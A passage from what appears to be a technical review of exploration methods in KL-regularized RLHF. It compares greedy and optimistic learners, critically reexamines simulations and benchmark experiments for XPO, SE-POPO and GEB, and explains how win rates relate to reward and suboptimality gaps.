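In each round of the learning run, the learner picks two responses, and the simulator draws a label from the true win probability. The learner receives only this label and uses it to update its estimate and its policy. The simulator uses the ground truth to calculate that policy's suboptimality gap and adds it to the total. The gap is calculated from the policy's probabilities, so in the two-response example, a learner that gives the better response a probability of 0.3 has a gap of 0.024 whichever responses it picks.

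Even the worst opponent, which makes the duality gap so awkward to measure for a language model, takes only a sum over the responses. With a KL penalty on both players, the one-sided gap is

gap(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log Σ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π)/β) − 1/2

For the policy that always answers A in the cyclic population, the gap is 0.57 with the penalty at β = 0.5, compared with 1/6 without it.

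These calculations may be inexact for two reasons. First, the objective averages over prompts, and the experimenter can only approximate that average when prompts come from a continuous range, as in the simulations by Wu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by having no prompts. Second, numerical errors accumulate. If an imprecise equilibrium solver adds 0.001 to every gap, regret is 10 too high after 10,000 rounds, and the excess grows linearly.

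### Greedy and optimistic learners side by side

Wu and colleagues ran simulations to check that a greedy learner doesn't need a bonus. Lee and colleagues also tested greedy learning, over a much wider range of β, but didn't compare it with another algorithm.

| | Greedy sampling (Wu) | Bilinear preferences (Lee) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Bradley–Terry and general | General |
| Responses | 6 | 20 or 40 |
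| Features per response | 5 | 5 or 10 |
| Prompts | A new random one each round | None |
| β | 1; also 1/2 and 1/3 for the greedy learner | From 100 down to 0.0001 |
| Rounds | Not specified in the text | 10,000 |
| Repetitions | 5 | 20 |
| Error bars | Standard deviation | Standard deviation |
| Fitted growth rate | No | Yes, log T and √T |

The Bradley–Terry comparison isolates the effect of the bonus well, because the greedy and optimistic learners both take their second response from the reference policy. The optimistic learner adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses about which the labels provide little information. Wu and colleagues compared bonus coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 with a greedy learner, whose coefficient is zero. They report very similar convergence for all three, with slightly higher regret for the greedy learner as the run goes on.

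They link this difference to the factor exp(1/β) in the greedy bound. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, but an upper bound can't show that it affects the learner's actual performance. Lowering β would be a better check, since the factor rises to 7.4 at β = 1/2 and to 20 at β = 1/3. Wu and colleagues ran the greedy learner at these values, but without an optimistic learner for comparison, and they conclude only that it converges. The difference may also be due to chance, since with five runs a 95% confidence interval for an average extends about 1.2 standard deviations to either side.

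Their test under the general preference model is weaker. In the optimistic theory, the second response should be as informative as possible, but they found this too hard to compute. They instead sampled candidates from the learner's own policy and kept the best, using tournaments of size one and three. Read literally, a tournament of one is just a second sample from the current policy, and a tournament of three picks the best response, not the one the learner is most uncertain about.

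There is also very little to learn in this problem. Wu and colleagues draw every entry of the preference parameter, the prompts and the responses from the range between 0 and 1. The probability that one response beats another is then a sum of 125 positive terms divided by the total of two such sums. These sums come out nearly equal, so a response typically beats another with a probability between about 48% and 52%. If the code follows this description, a uniform reference policy at β = 1 has a gap of roughly 0.0001 before any learning, which leaves hardly any room for one learner to outperform another. (The Bradley–Terry problem has more to learn, although its rewards average about 3 unless the code rescales them, while the theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1.)

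The choice of β further limits the conclusions. At β = 1, far above the range in which the example against online DPO applies, a learner soon sees every response that matters. The theorems therefore predict a near tie between greedy and optimistic learners, and the simulations produced one. The simulations don't show what happens at β = 0.05, where theorists expect the two to differ. Wu and colleagues also didn't test the offline theorems in the same paper, since they ran neither an offline simulation nor a pessimistic baseline, which would avoid responses with uncertain rewards.

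### Telling logarithmic from square-root growth

Two learners with similar curves probably have similar growth rates, but the similarity doesn't reveal whether the rate is logarithmic. Nor does a curve that flattens, because √T flattens too: its slope at round 10,000 is a tenth of its slope at round 100. Suppose one learner's regret is 10 · log T and another's is √T:

| T | Regret of 10 · log T | Regret of √T | Gap in round T, first learner | Gap in round T, second learner |
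|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 32 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The learner with the better rate has the higher regret until about round 8,100. After 1,000 rounds, its regret is twice the other learner's. Comparing levels of regret over a short horizon therefore can't show which learner has the better rate, because the constants determine which curve is lower.

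Growth factors are more informative, but they also mislead over short runs. Between 100 and 1,000 rounds, log T grows by a factor of 1.5, (log T)² by 2.25 and √T by 3.2. If the learner with √T regret also loses 20 units at the start, its total regret grows by a factor of only 1.7, which looks logarithmic.

The regret added by each doubling of T excludes this start-up loss. The first learner adds 6.9 per doubling. The second adds 21 between rounds 2,500 and 5,000 and 29 between rounds 5,000 and 10,000, and the amount keeps growing by 41% per doubling. Individual gaps, which the experimenter already has in a simulation, separate the two learners earlier than the totals do. The gap times the round number stays constant under logarithmic regret and grows like √t under square-root regret. In the table, the second learner's gap is larger from round 400 onwards.

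### Fitted rates for bilinear preferences

Lee and colleagues fit growth rates of regret. Their hidden parameter is a matrix of rank 2, which places each response at a point in a plane. Whether one response tends to beat another depends on whether the turn around the origin from the first point to the second is clockwise or counterclockwise, so responses spread around the origin can form preference cycles. The learner plays the equilibrium for its current estimate of the matrix, while its opponent picks responses uniformly at random to collect information. Only the learner's choices count toward regret.

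Lee and colleagues report that regret closely follows log T at β = 100 and √T at β = 0.001. They then fitted both models at each β and compared R², the share of variation each model explains. Their theorem predicts this kind of change because its bound is the smaller of a (log T)² term proportional to 1/β and a √T term that doesn't depend on β.

This is the best evidence on growth rates among these simulations, but R² distinguishes growth rates poorly. If regret follows √T exactly, fitting a + b · log t at evenly spaced rounds still gives an R² of 0.89. The theorem's rate, (log T)², would give 0.98 under the logarithmic model and 0.95 under the square-root model over 10,000 rounds. A good logarithmic fit therefore can't distinguish log T from (log T)², and a small difference in R² is weak evidence about which of the two models is right.

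Regret is most clearly logarithmic at β = 100, but this case is also very easy. The penalty is so strong that the equilibrium changes the probability of each response by at most about 1%. A learner that ignored every label and stayed at the reference policy would accumulate a regret of at most T/(8β), or 12.5 over the whole run. The learner therefore has almost nothing to gain from the labels, though the shape of the curve is still informative.

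The same reasoning weakens another result, Lee and colleagues' finding that final regret first grows in proportion to 1/β and then levels off as the penalty weakens. They call this a perfect match with their bound, but the learner that ignores every label would show the same pattern. Its gap is roughly proportional to 1/β when the penalty is strong, and it levels off when the penalty is weak because win probabilities can't exceed 1. To tell whether a learner is learning, we have to look at how its regret grows over time.

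Where the change between the two rates occurs would be more revealing. Equating the two parts of the bound gives a formula for it:

β_cross = d² · log(T/d) / √(κ · C_min · T)

In this formula, d is the number of features, C_min measures how well the responses cover the feature space, and κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible comparisons. With the matrices that Lee and colleagues used, κ is at most 0.028 for five features and 0.00085 for ten, and C_min is at most 1/d. Up to constants, the change of regime should therefore come at a β of at least 26 for five features and at least 750 for ten, which is outside the tested range. Ji and colleagues' boundary for bandits with reward feedback, √(K/T), is 0.045 for 20 responses and 0.063 for 40. Values of β between 0.05 and 1 would thus fall in the square-root regime by the first formula but mostly in the logarithmic regime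 by Ji and colleagues' formula.

Lee and colleagues stress that the predicted shift is towards stronger regularization with more features. Both formulas predict that direction for their two designs, so observing it would not favour either formula. Hidden constants could explain much of the difference between the formulas, but measuring the crossover would at least show which one predicts it better.

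Testing a worst-case rate requires a search for hard problems, which the simulations also lacked. Lee and colleagues draw the strength of the preferences at random, then rescale the matrix to a fixed magnitude. When the matrix has rank 2, rescaling cancels the random draw, so every problem of a given size has equally strong preferences and only the directions vary.

### What forty responses leave out

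The simulations support the claim that a greedy learner without a bonus can learn efficiently when the penalty is strong and the data cover all responses. They give less direct evidence about why, because the published results measure regret, which reflects all the causes together. The theory attributes the fast rate to a gap that shrinks with the square of the estimation error. Both quantities are known in a simulation, so an experimenter could plot the gap against the error on logarithmic axes, where a slope of 2 would support this explanation.

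Small problems also remove the main obstacle to exploration. A learner that draws uniformly from 20 responses needs about 72 draws on average to see them all, and one that draws from 40 needs about 171. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, can produce about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. Making the best response very rare, as in the coverage test described earlier, would imitate this difficulty in a small problem. Lee and colleagues instead made the reference policy uniform, which guarantees good coverage of the responses from the start.

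The learners' reward or preference functions also have the same form as the true ones, so enough labels will identify the truth. Fitting a logistic model with a few dozen parameters is a convex problem, so a standard optimizer can find the best fit, and computing the equilibrium takes little time. Lee and colleagues ran all their simulations on ordinary processors in a few hours. A neural network may be unable to represent the true reward, and training may not find the best fit. A language model's policy also changes through a limited number of gradient steps instead of being set directly to the optimum. Its suboptimality gap could therefore stop shrinking for reasons that are absent from small simulations.

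### Private labels

Research on privacy raises a question that would suit a small simulation well. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, a different group from the one behind greedy sampling, study labelers who don't want to reveal their true preferences. Each labeler reports the true preference with probability α = e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and the opposite otherwise, so nobody can be sure what any one person preferred. The privacy parameter λ is small when privacy is strong. (It usually goes by ε, which here already denotes the target gap.)

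In their theorems, the false labels reduce the effective number of labels from n to (2α − 1)² · n. The offline gap shrinks in inverse proportion to this number, and the regret bound for the online algorithm grows by a factor of 1/(2α − 1)². That factor is 1.7 at λ = 2, 17 at λ = 0.5 and 400 at λ = 0.1. An experimenter could flip simulated labels at several values of λ and plot the learning curves against the effective number of labels to see whether they coincide.

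Wu, Thareja and colleagues did not run such a simulation. They describe the online algorithm as computationally intractable and tested only the offline one, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. The intractability applies to large classes of reward functions. With linear rewards, the uncertainty bonus has a closed form, so the greedy-sampling simulations could include an optimistic learner.

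Their experiment used 38,821 training comparisons of assistant responses. They fitted a reward model to the privatized labels and then trained the policy with PPO at β = 0.1:

| λ | Chance that a label is true | Effective labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | about 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | about 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | about 22,500 | 0.607 |

The effective numbers follow from the formula. The reference policy had a win rate of 0.538, and DPO trained on the true labels reached 0.704. As expected, weaker privacy gave better results, but the table of win rates has no error bars. If each win rate was computed from all 2,313 held-out comparisons, its standard error is about 0.01. In that case, the improvement over the reference policy is clear at λ = 2 but could be due to chance at λ = 0.5.

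These results do not test the factor (2α − 1)². Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, the effective number of labels grows almost tenfold, so the bound on the gap falls almost tenfold. The gap itself can't be measured and compared with that prediction because the optimal policy is unknown. It is also unclear how much privacy lowers performance, because the experiment includes no run of the same algorithm on true labels. The difference between 0.607 and 0.704 therefore combines the effect of false labels with the effect of using different algorithms, DPO and PPO with a reward model.

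## Language-model experiments scored by benchmark win rate

Because researchers can't compute a language model's suboptimality gap, they test an exploration bonus by training a chat model twice, with and without the bonus, and comparing how often a judge prefers each model's answers. XPO, SE-POPO and several related methods have been tested this way, and the model trained with the bonus usually has a win rate one to four points higher. Only one of the papers estimates in its main text how much scores vary between training runs, and it reports variation of up to three or four points.

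### The common design

The experiments follow a recipe that Dong and colleagues published as open-source code in 2024. It starts from a version of Llama-3-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on demonstrations, and trains it for three rounds. In each round, the current policy answers a new set of prompts (about 20,000 in the XPO experiment), a separate preference model picks the better of two responses, and a DPO-style update follows. Because no person labels anything, tens of thousands of new labels per round are affordable, and the researcher can use the same labeller to score the result.

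The relevant baseline is iterative DPO without the bonus, using the same prompts, labeller and number of rounds. Comparisons with other models, such as Meta's chat version of Llama 3, mix the effect of the bonus with many other differences.

Three public benchmarks supply most of the scores. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the model's answers against those of an older GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions and reports GPT-4's ratings of the answers, from 1 to 10, instead of a win rate.

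### XPO with and without its bonus

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in their preprint of May 2024. These are the scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard:

| | AlpacaEval 2, iterative DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, iterative DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| After round 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| After round 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
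| After round 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

XPO leads by 2.0 points on one benchmark and 2.3 on the other. Xie and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and warn that scores on both benchmarks can differ by up to 3 or 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so the seed alone could explain either lead. Leading on both benchmarks adds little evidence that XPO is better, because the same two trained models were tested on each, and a lucky training run would raise a model's score on both.

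The order of the results fits exploration rather well, though, since exploring might lower the score slightly at first and then raise it by producing better data. In round one both algorithms train on responses from the reference policy, so the only difference is the bonus in the loss, and XPO is slightly behind. It pulls ahead in rounds two and three, when it trains on responses from its own policies. Xie and colleagues set α, the strength of the bonus, to 10⁻⁵ in the first round, 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the second and zero in the third, so any effect of the bonus on the final score must have come through the first two rounds. But with one run of each algorithm and gaps of one to three points, chance could produce the same sequence.

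The preprint also presents XPO as more sample-efficient than DPO without deliberate exploration. The evidence is a comparison between XPO, which uses two responses per prompt, and the final model of Dong and colleagues, who generated eight and trained on the best and the worst. XPO scores lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). However, iterative DPO with two responses and no bonus also beats the eight-response model on Arena-Hard, by 24.9 to 23.1, so on that benchmark, at least, the saving in responses doesn't depend on the bonus.

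After round three, XPO and iterative DPO have almost the same average score on nine academic tests, 59.6 and 59.5 respectively. XPO is ahead on all five tests in the main text, by 3.0 points on the school mathematics test GSM8K and by less than one point on each of the others. It is behind on all four tests in the appendix, including by 2.1 points on TruthfulQA.

In the version published at ICLR 2025, Xie and colleagues describe their focus as "purely theoretical". Neither the main text nor the appendix contains experiments, and the abstract no longer mentions empirical performance. The peer-reviewed support for XPO is therefore its theorem, while the win rates come from the preprint.

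### SE-POPO and the choice of judge

Chen and colleagues kept the three-round design, used a different reward model as labeller, and ran XPO themselves alongside SE-POPO and iterative DPO. They scored the models with the training labeller as well as on public benchmarks. After round three:

| | Held-out prompts, training labeller (win rate) | AlpacaEval prompts, training labeller (win rate) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
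|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads in every column of scores. Its main text gives no seeds or error bars.

Chen and colleagues argue that training and evaluation should use the same judge, since in practice the same people would supply both sets of judgments, and that public benchmarks offer little insight into how well an RLHF algorithm works. The theorems support this view because they bound the gap under the reward that produced the labels, not under GPT-4's preferences. When the same judge is used for both, SE-POPO gains 1.0 point over iterative DPO on held-out prompts and 1.1 on AlpacaEval prompts. It gains more, 4.0 points, on one of the public benchmarks that Chen and colleagues discount.

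These results are also little evidence for or against SE-POPO's distinguishing claim, that it handles a wide reward range better than XPO. Under the training labeller, SE-POPO leads XPO by 0.3 points on one set of prompts and 0.6 on the other. Its lead in average reward is 0.06 and 0.01, respectively. Chen and colleagues did not vary the reward range, so their results don't show whether the lead would grow as the range widens.

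The paper also runs a more direct test of SE-POPO's premise that a weak opponent slows learning. It trains iterative DPO in two ways, once with both responses from the current policy and once with one of them from the reference policy. With both responses from the current policy, the trained model won 86.95% of comparisons against the reference policy after round two and 91.24% after round three. With one response from the reference policy, it won 86.83% and 89.44%. The rewards differed more. According to the text, their distribution hardly moved between rounds two and three when the reference policy supplied one response, but moved clearly when it didn't.

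(The printed table of average rewards contradicts the text. It gives the better third-round figure, −0.02, to the version that uses the reference policy, and −2.63 to the other. The two entries have probably changed places, since −0.02 is also the average reward that the main results list for ordinary iterative DPO.)

If the entries are swapped, the choice of opponent changed average reward by about 2.6 units after round three, while adding either bonus to iterative DPO raised it by about 0.6 on the same prompts. This is good evidence that the opponent matters, but weaker evidence for the reward-range explanation, since the version that draws both responses from the current policy also gets twice as many examples of that policy's behavior. The experiment also suggests that XPO would have scored worse if its implementation had followed its theorem, which takes the second response from the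 reference policy.

The bonus also lengthens responses, by about 4% for XPO and SE-POPO compared with iterative DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the form of the bonus, which rewards lowering the probability of sampled responses relative to the reference policy and so favours longer ones. The length-controlled score is meant to remove the benefit of length. MT-Bench has no such correction, yet XPO scores slightly below iterative DPO on it despite giving longer responses.

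### Do the earlier bonuses explore at all?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) make a more basic objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They argue that earlier bonuses fail to make a learner optimistic and can even favour responses that are already likely under the reference policy. They criticise XPO, VPO and self-exploring language models (SELM), a method by Zhang and colleagues that adds a similar bonus to DPO.

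The argument starts from a learner that chooses its reward function by minimizing

label loss − κ · (best attainable value of J under that reward function)

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. The learner looks for rewards that explain the labels and also promise a high value. Li and colleagues prove that with the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the resulting policies.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the reward's additive constant undetermined. In the two-response example, adding 10 to both rewards raises the best attainable value from 0.247 to 10.247 without changing the label probabilities or the optimal policy. The learner can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large without exploring.

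With some other penalties, the bonus is harmful. If the penalty is the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it pulls the learner back to the policy it started from. The claim that earlier bonuses favour likely responses comes from this part of the analysis. SELM, XPO and VPO all use the usual KL penalty, for which the lemma shows only that the bonus has no effect.

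This holds only while the constant is free, and VPO fixes the constant by requiring rewards to average zero under its calibration policy. In the two-response example, with the reference policy used for calibration, the best attainable value is 0.147 if the learner estimates that the rare response is better by 1, 0.725 if it estimates that the response is better by 2, and 0.148 if it estimates that the response is worse by 2. The bonus now favours high estimates of the rare response's reward, as an optimistic bonus should. XPO achieves the same effect with a bonus that acts directly on the probabilities of the reference policy's responses.

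Li and colleagues largely concede this. They define a bonus as optimistic if it raises a response's probability more strongly the rarer the response is in the data, using the reference policy as a proxy for the data. They show that the bonuses SELM, XPO, VPO and SE-POPO actually use are special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), whose members all meet this definition. They attribute the earlier methods' success to "approximations and adaptations" in the code. That may be true of some of these methods, but the bonus in XPO's theorem already has the form used in its code, so the objection doesn't affect XPO's guarantee. The GEB theorem establishes only that the bonus pushes in the right direction, and gives no bound on regret or on the number of labels.

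### The bonuses side by side

Li and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods with a common setup, which makes theirs the widest comparison available. They trained two starting models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, for three rounds, and measured win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts with 64 samples per prompt. They also included the version with the free constant, which they call the Failed Exploratory Bonus. Under the usual KL penalty:

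| | Mistral, held-out prompts | Llama, held-out prompts | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 | 25.72 |
| Failed Exploratory Bonus | 78.42 | 73.11 | 25.72 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 | – |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 | – |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 | – |
| GEB with −π | 81.00 | 74.34 | 28.27 |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.00 | 74.76 | 26.10 |
| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71 | 74.98 | 24.90 |

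When the Failed Exploratory Bonus is constant, its win rate matches DPO's to the last digit. This doesn't independently confirm the lemma, because a constant bonus has no gradient and so leaves the training unchanged. The other penalties do test the theory, which predicts a pull towards the reference policy. With these penalties, the failed bonus has a lower win rate than DPO in three of four comparisons, by 1 to 4 points, and a win rate 0.6 points higher in the fourth, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

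SELM, XPO and VPO each score above DPO with one starting model and below it with the other. Two runs are too few to show whether these bonuses consistently help or hurt. GEB is more consistent on held-out prompts, beating DPO in all six cases by 1.2 to 2.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2, one of its three versions gains 2.6 points, another gains 0.4, and the third loses 0.8.

Li and colleagues give no seeds or error bars in the main text, but the table allows a rough estimate of the noise. By their account, SELM and XPO implement the same bonus, the average of log π over the reference policy's responses. Yet XPO scores 2.2 points above SELM with Mistral and 1.8 points below it with Llama.

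GEB's arctanh version also belongs in this group. For a small probability π, arctanh(1 − π) is almost exactly a constant minus half of log π, so if the code applies it to whole responses, it differs from XPO's bonus almost only in its coefficient. It ties with XPO on Mistral and beats it by 2.6 points on Llama. Coefficients and other settings may explain part of these differences. Still, win rates differ about as much between methods with nearly the same bonus as between the best bonus and no bonus.

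In the same paper, Li and colleagues checked whether the bonus changes which responses the model tries. They plotted the reference policy's log-probability for responses from the last round and found more low-probability responses under GEB than under DPO. Longer responses also have lower probability, so without a correction for length, a bonus that lengthens answers would shift the plot in the same direction. The share of distinct word sequences in the responses hardly changes. For three-word sequences, it is 0.635 under DPO and between 0.632 and 0.640 under the three versions of GEB. Neither measurement includes SELM, XPO or VPO, which use the earlier bonuses, so neither tests the claim that those bonuses stay close to the reference policy.

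### Where correct answers are rarer

None of the chat experiments makes good responses deliberately rare, though this is the condition under which theory expects a bonus to matter. Li and colleagues come closest in an experiment on mathematics. They started from about 17,000 problems and removed some 5,000 that the reference policy, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts. On the remaining 12,000 they trained DPO and the three versions of GEB, with an automatic checker in place of a preference model, and then counted a test problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was right:

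| | DPO | GEB, range of three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |
| Average | 56.9 | 61.9–62.8 |

The gains average about five points, are clearly larger than those in chat, and appear in all three versions. This result fits the coverage argument better than any other language-model result.

This experiment is still some way from a proper test of the theory. Calling these answers "rare" is an overstatement, because a problem that the reference policy solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of passing the filter. There is also no matching run on the 5,000 easy problems, where GEB's advantage should shrink. Without that run, the effect of rarity can only be judged by comparison with the chat experiments, which also used different models, labels and scores. The score may also favour GEB, since counting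 the best of 16 attempts rewards variety even when the typical attempt is no better.

### From the theorems to the code

All these experiments run something other than the algorithm in the theorem. Some changes are routine, such as a few passes of gradient descent in place of exact minimization. Others alter the exploration itself:

| | Analysed algorithm | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| XPO, rounds | One label per round, or large batches over many rounds | Three rounds of about 20,000 pairs |
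| XPO, second response | From a fixed policy, such as the reference policy | From the current policy |
| XPO, bonus strength | One value, set by a formula | 10⁻⁵, then 5 × 10⁻⁶, then zero |
| XPO, policy returned | Best of the run | Last of the run |
| SE-POPO, rounds | About R_max intervals with many updates in each | Three rounds in all |
| SE-POPO, bonus | Estimated chance that the new policy beats the current opponent | Only the part that depends on the opponent's responses |
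| SE-POPO, policy returned | Random choice among the policies of the last interval | Last of the run |
| GEB, bonus | Average over the reference policy's responses | Rejected responses only |

VPO's guarantee covers only linear bandits, so it does not apply to neural networks. SELM gives no bound on the number of labels.

The small number of rounds is the hardest departure from the theory to excuse in the XPO experiment. In the ICLR version, Xie and colleagues added a theorem for large batches. With K labels in each of T rounds, the gap of the best policy is at most of order V_max · C_cov / T plus the original XPO bound divided by √K. Larger batches reduce only the second term. With V_max = R_max = 5, a coverability of 10 and three rounds, the first term is about 17 before constants, whereas even the reference policy has a gap of at most 5. The guarantee is therefore vacuous for a three-round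 run, however many labels each round has. Reducing the first term to 0.5 takes about 100 rounds. The theorem also requires the second response to come from a fixed policy, which the experiment in the preprint doesn't do. Three rounds may still be enough in practice.

The bonus also differs in strength. With the preprint's β of 0.1 and 60,000 pairs, the earlier calculation gives an α of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, again ignoring the constant. The preprint's first-round value is about 1,700 times larger, but it changes the objective by only about 0.002 for a response with a log-probability of −200. Xie and colleagues also cap the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy at ±500 inside the bonus to keep training stable.

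Li and colleagues report that performance is stable as long as the bonus is between a hundredth and a millionth of the main loss, and returns to the baseline when the bonus is even smaller. This wide range is convenient for users, but it somewhat weakens the evidence that the bonus itself affects performance, since one would expect a ten-thousandfold change in its strength to change the scores at least slightly.

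Chen and colleagues simplified SE-POPO's bonus to reduce computation. The full version needs new responses from the policy at every training step, which they found extremely slow, and their attempt to reuse old responses with corrective weights gave very poor results. They prove that dropping the part that needs new responses changes the bonus by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between the reward-maximizing policy and the reference policy. This bound is small in a bandit problem with a handful of responses. In a language model, if the best response has a log-probability of −200 under the reference policy, the divergence is 200, and at β = 0.1 the bound is 10. Both versions of the bonus lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative here only when β is below 0.01.

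Li and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in applying GEB's bonus only to rejected responses, to avoid lowering the probability of responses that the labeller preferred. This restriction also makes the experiment harder to interpret. The DPO loss already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so a bonus that lowers it further could help simply by giving those responses more weight, rather than through optimism. Running DPO with extra weight on rejected responses but no optimism bonus would separate the two explanations.

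A response with a log-probability of −200 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. If GEB used such probabilities directly, its −π bonus would be far too small to influence training and its 1/π bonus far too large to compute with. The code presumably rescales the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens, but the theorem doesn't cover rescaled probabilities.

Finally, it is unclear whether the experiments reach the regime where passive exploration should fail. The preprint's β of 0.1 lies just above the range covered by Proposition 2.1. The ICLR version adds a similar result, that online DPO can fail for any reference policy given enough possible responses, but it covers β only up to about 0.09. Both results assume rewards between 0 and 1. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, average rewards differ by several units between models, and on that scale a β of 0.1 would be a weak penalty, well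 inside the difficult regime. Yet iterative DPO without any bonus improves in every round of that experiment, from 62% to 72% on held-out prompts, so the starting model evidently produces enough good responses for passive exploration to make progress.

The table below lists each guarantee with the gain over the matching run without a bonus. Gains are in points of win rate after round three, and "held-out" means held-out prompts judged by the training labeller.

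| Method | Guarantee | Gain over the baseline without a bonus | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Label bound that scales with coverability | Preprint: +2.0 (AlpacaEval 2), +2.3 (Arena-Hard). Re-run by Chen and colleagues: +2.1 (AlpacaEval 2), +0.6 (held-out). Re-run by Li and colleagues: +1.3 and −0.7 (held-out) | Up to 3–4 points between seeds, in the preprint |
| SELM | No label bound | Re-run by Li and colleagues: −0.9 and +1.1 (held-out) | None in the main text of the re-run |
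| VPO | Label bound for linear bandits, exponential in the regularization parameter | Re-run by Li and colleagues: +0.2 and −1.5 (held-out) | None in the main text of the re-run |
| SE-POPO | Label bound polynomial in the reward range | +4.0 (AlpacaEval 2), +1.0 (held-out) | None in the main text |
| GEB | Bonus favours rare responses; no label bound | +1.2 to +2.6 (held-out), −0.8 to +2.6 (AlpacaEval 2) | None in the main text |

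## What a win rate says about regret

The exploration bonuses tested on language models raise win rate by a few points, while the theorems bound the gap between the learned policy and the optimal policy on the regularized objective. To estimate that gap from a win rate, we would need to convert win rate to reward, account for the KL penalty, and know roughly how good the optimal policy is. A benchmark score doesn't provide the information for any of these steps, and the score itself is subject to error.

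### From win rate to reward

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge, and one model's responses beat the opponent's by the same reward difference Δ on every prompt. The win rate w is then σ(Δ), and solving for Δ gives

Δ = log( w / (1 − w) )

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41, and one of 90% to 2.2. Raising the win rate from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the reward difference, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. XPO's lead of 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2, at scores near 28%, corresponds to a gain of 0.10 in the reward difference.

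The common assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 fails on this benchmark, because it rules out win rates below 27% and the starting model in the XPO experiment had a win rate of 9%. A win rate that low requires a reward difference of at least 2.3 on some prompts.

In practice the difference varies from prompt to prompt, so the conversion no longer recovers the average. A model that is better than its opponent by 4 on half of the prompts and worse by 1 on the other half has an average advantage of 1.5. It wins 98.2% of the time on the first half and 26.9% on the second, or about 62.6% overall, which converts to an advantage of only 0.51. The logistic curve is nearly flat at 4, so the win rate barely reflects how large that advantage is. The converted advantage can even have the wrong sign. A model that is better by 4 on 30% of prompts and worse by 1 on the rest has an average advantage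 of 0.5, yet it wins only 48% of the time.

The remedy is to convert each win probability to log-odds before averaging. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that, under Bradley–Terry, average reward equals the average log-odds of winning over all pairs of responses, up to a constant that depends on the opponent. This requires a probability for each pair, because a single vote has infinite log-odds. The judge in AlpacaEval gives a probability, which Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) use in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* to estimate the quality difference on each instruction. However, the most confident judgments have a large effect on an average of log-odds. If the judge's probability on one prompt rises from 99% to 99.9%, the reward difference there grows by 2.3, and a language model's confidence is probably not that precise.

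The same arithmetic applies when users disagree, with 30% of users in place of 30% of prompts. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model and ask how much average utility a learner can lose by seeing only comparisons. If each user contributes one comparison, some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Then for every method there are populations in which the best response has at least 2.5 times the average utility that the method achieves. The problem extends to Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from very different users.

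### From reward to the suboptimality gap

A win rate does not include the KL penalty. In the two-response example, a policy that gives the better response 82% of the time beats the reference policy in 67% of comparisons, but the two policies have the same suboptimality gap, 0.147. The optimal policy beats the reference policy in only 58% of comparisons. A policy that always gives the better response beats it in 71%, but has a gap of 0.398.

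For two policies A and B, the exact relation under Bradley–Terry is

J(A) − J(B) = (average log-odds that A beats B) − β · [KL(A ‖ π_ref) − KL(B ‖ π_ref)]

At β = 0.1, the value in the XPO preprint, an increase of 1 in KL divergence raises the KL penalty by 0.10, which is enough to cancel the 2.0-point lead. Such an increase is quite possible, since the bonus is meant to move the policy away from the reference policy's usual responses.

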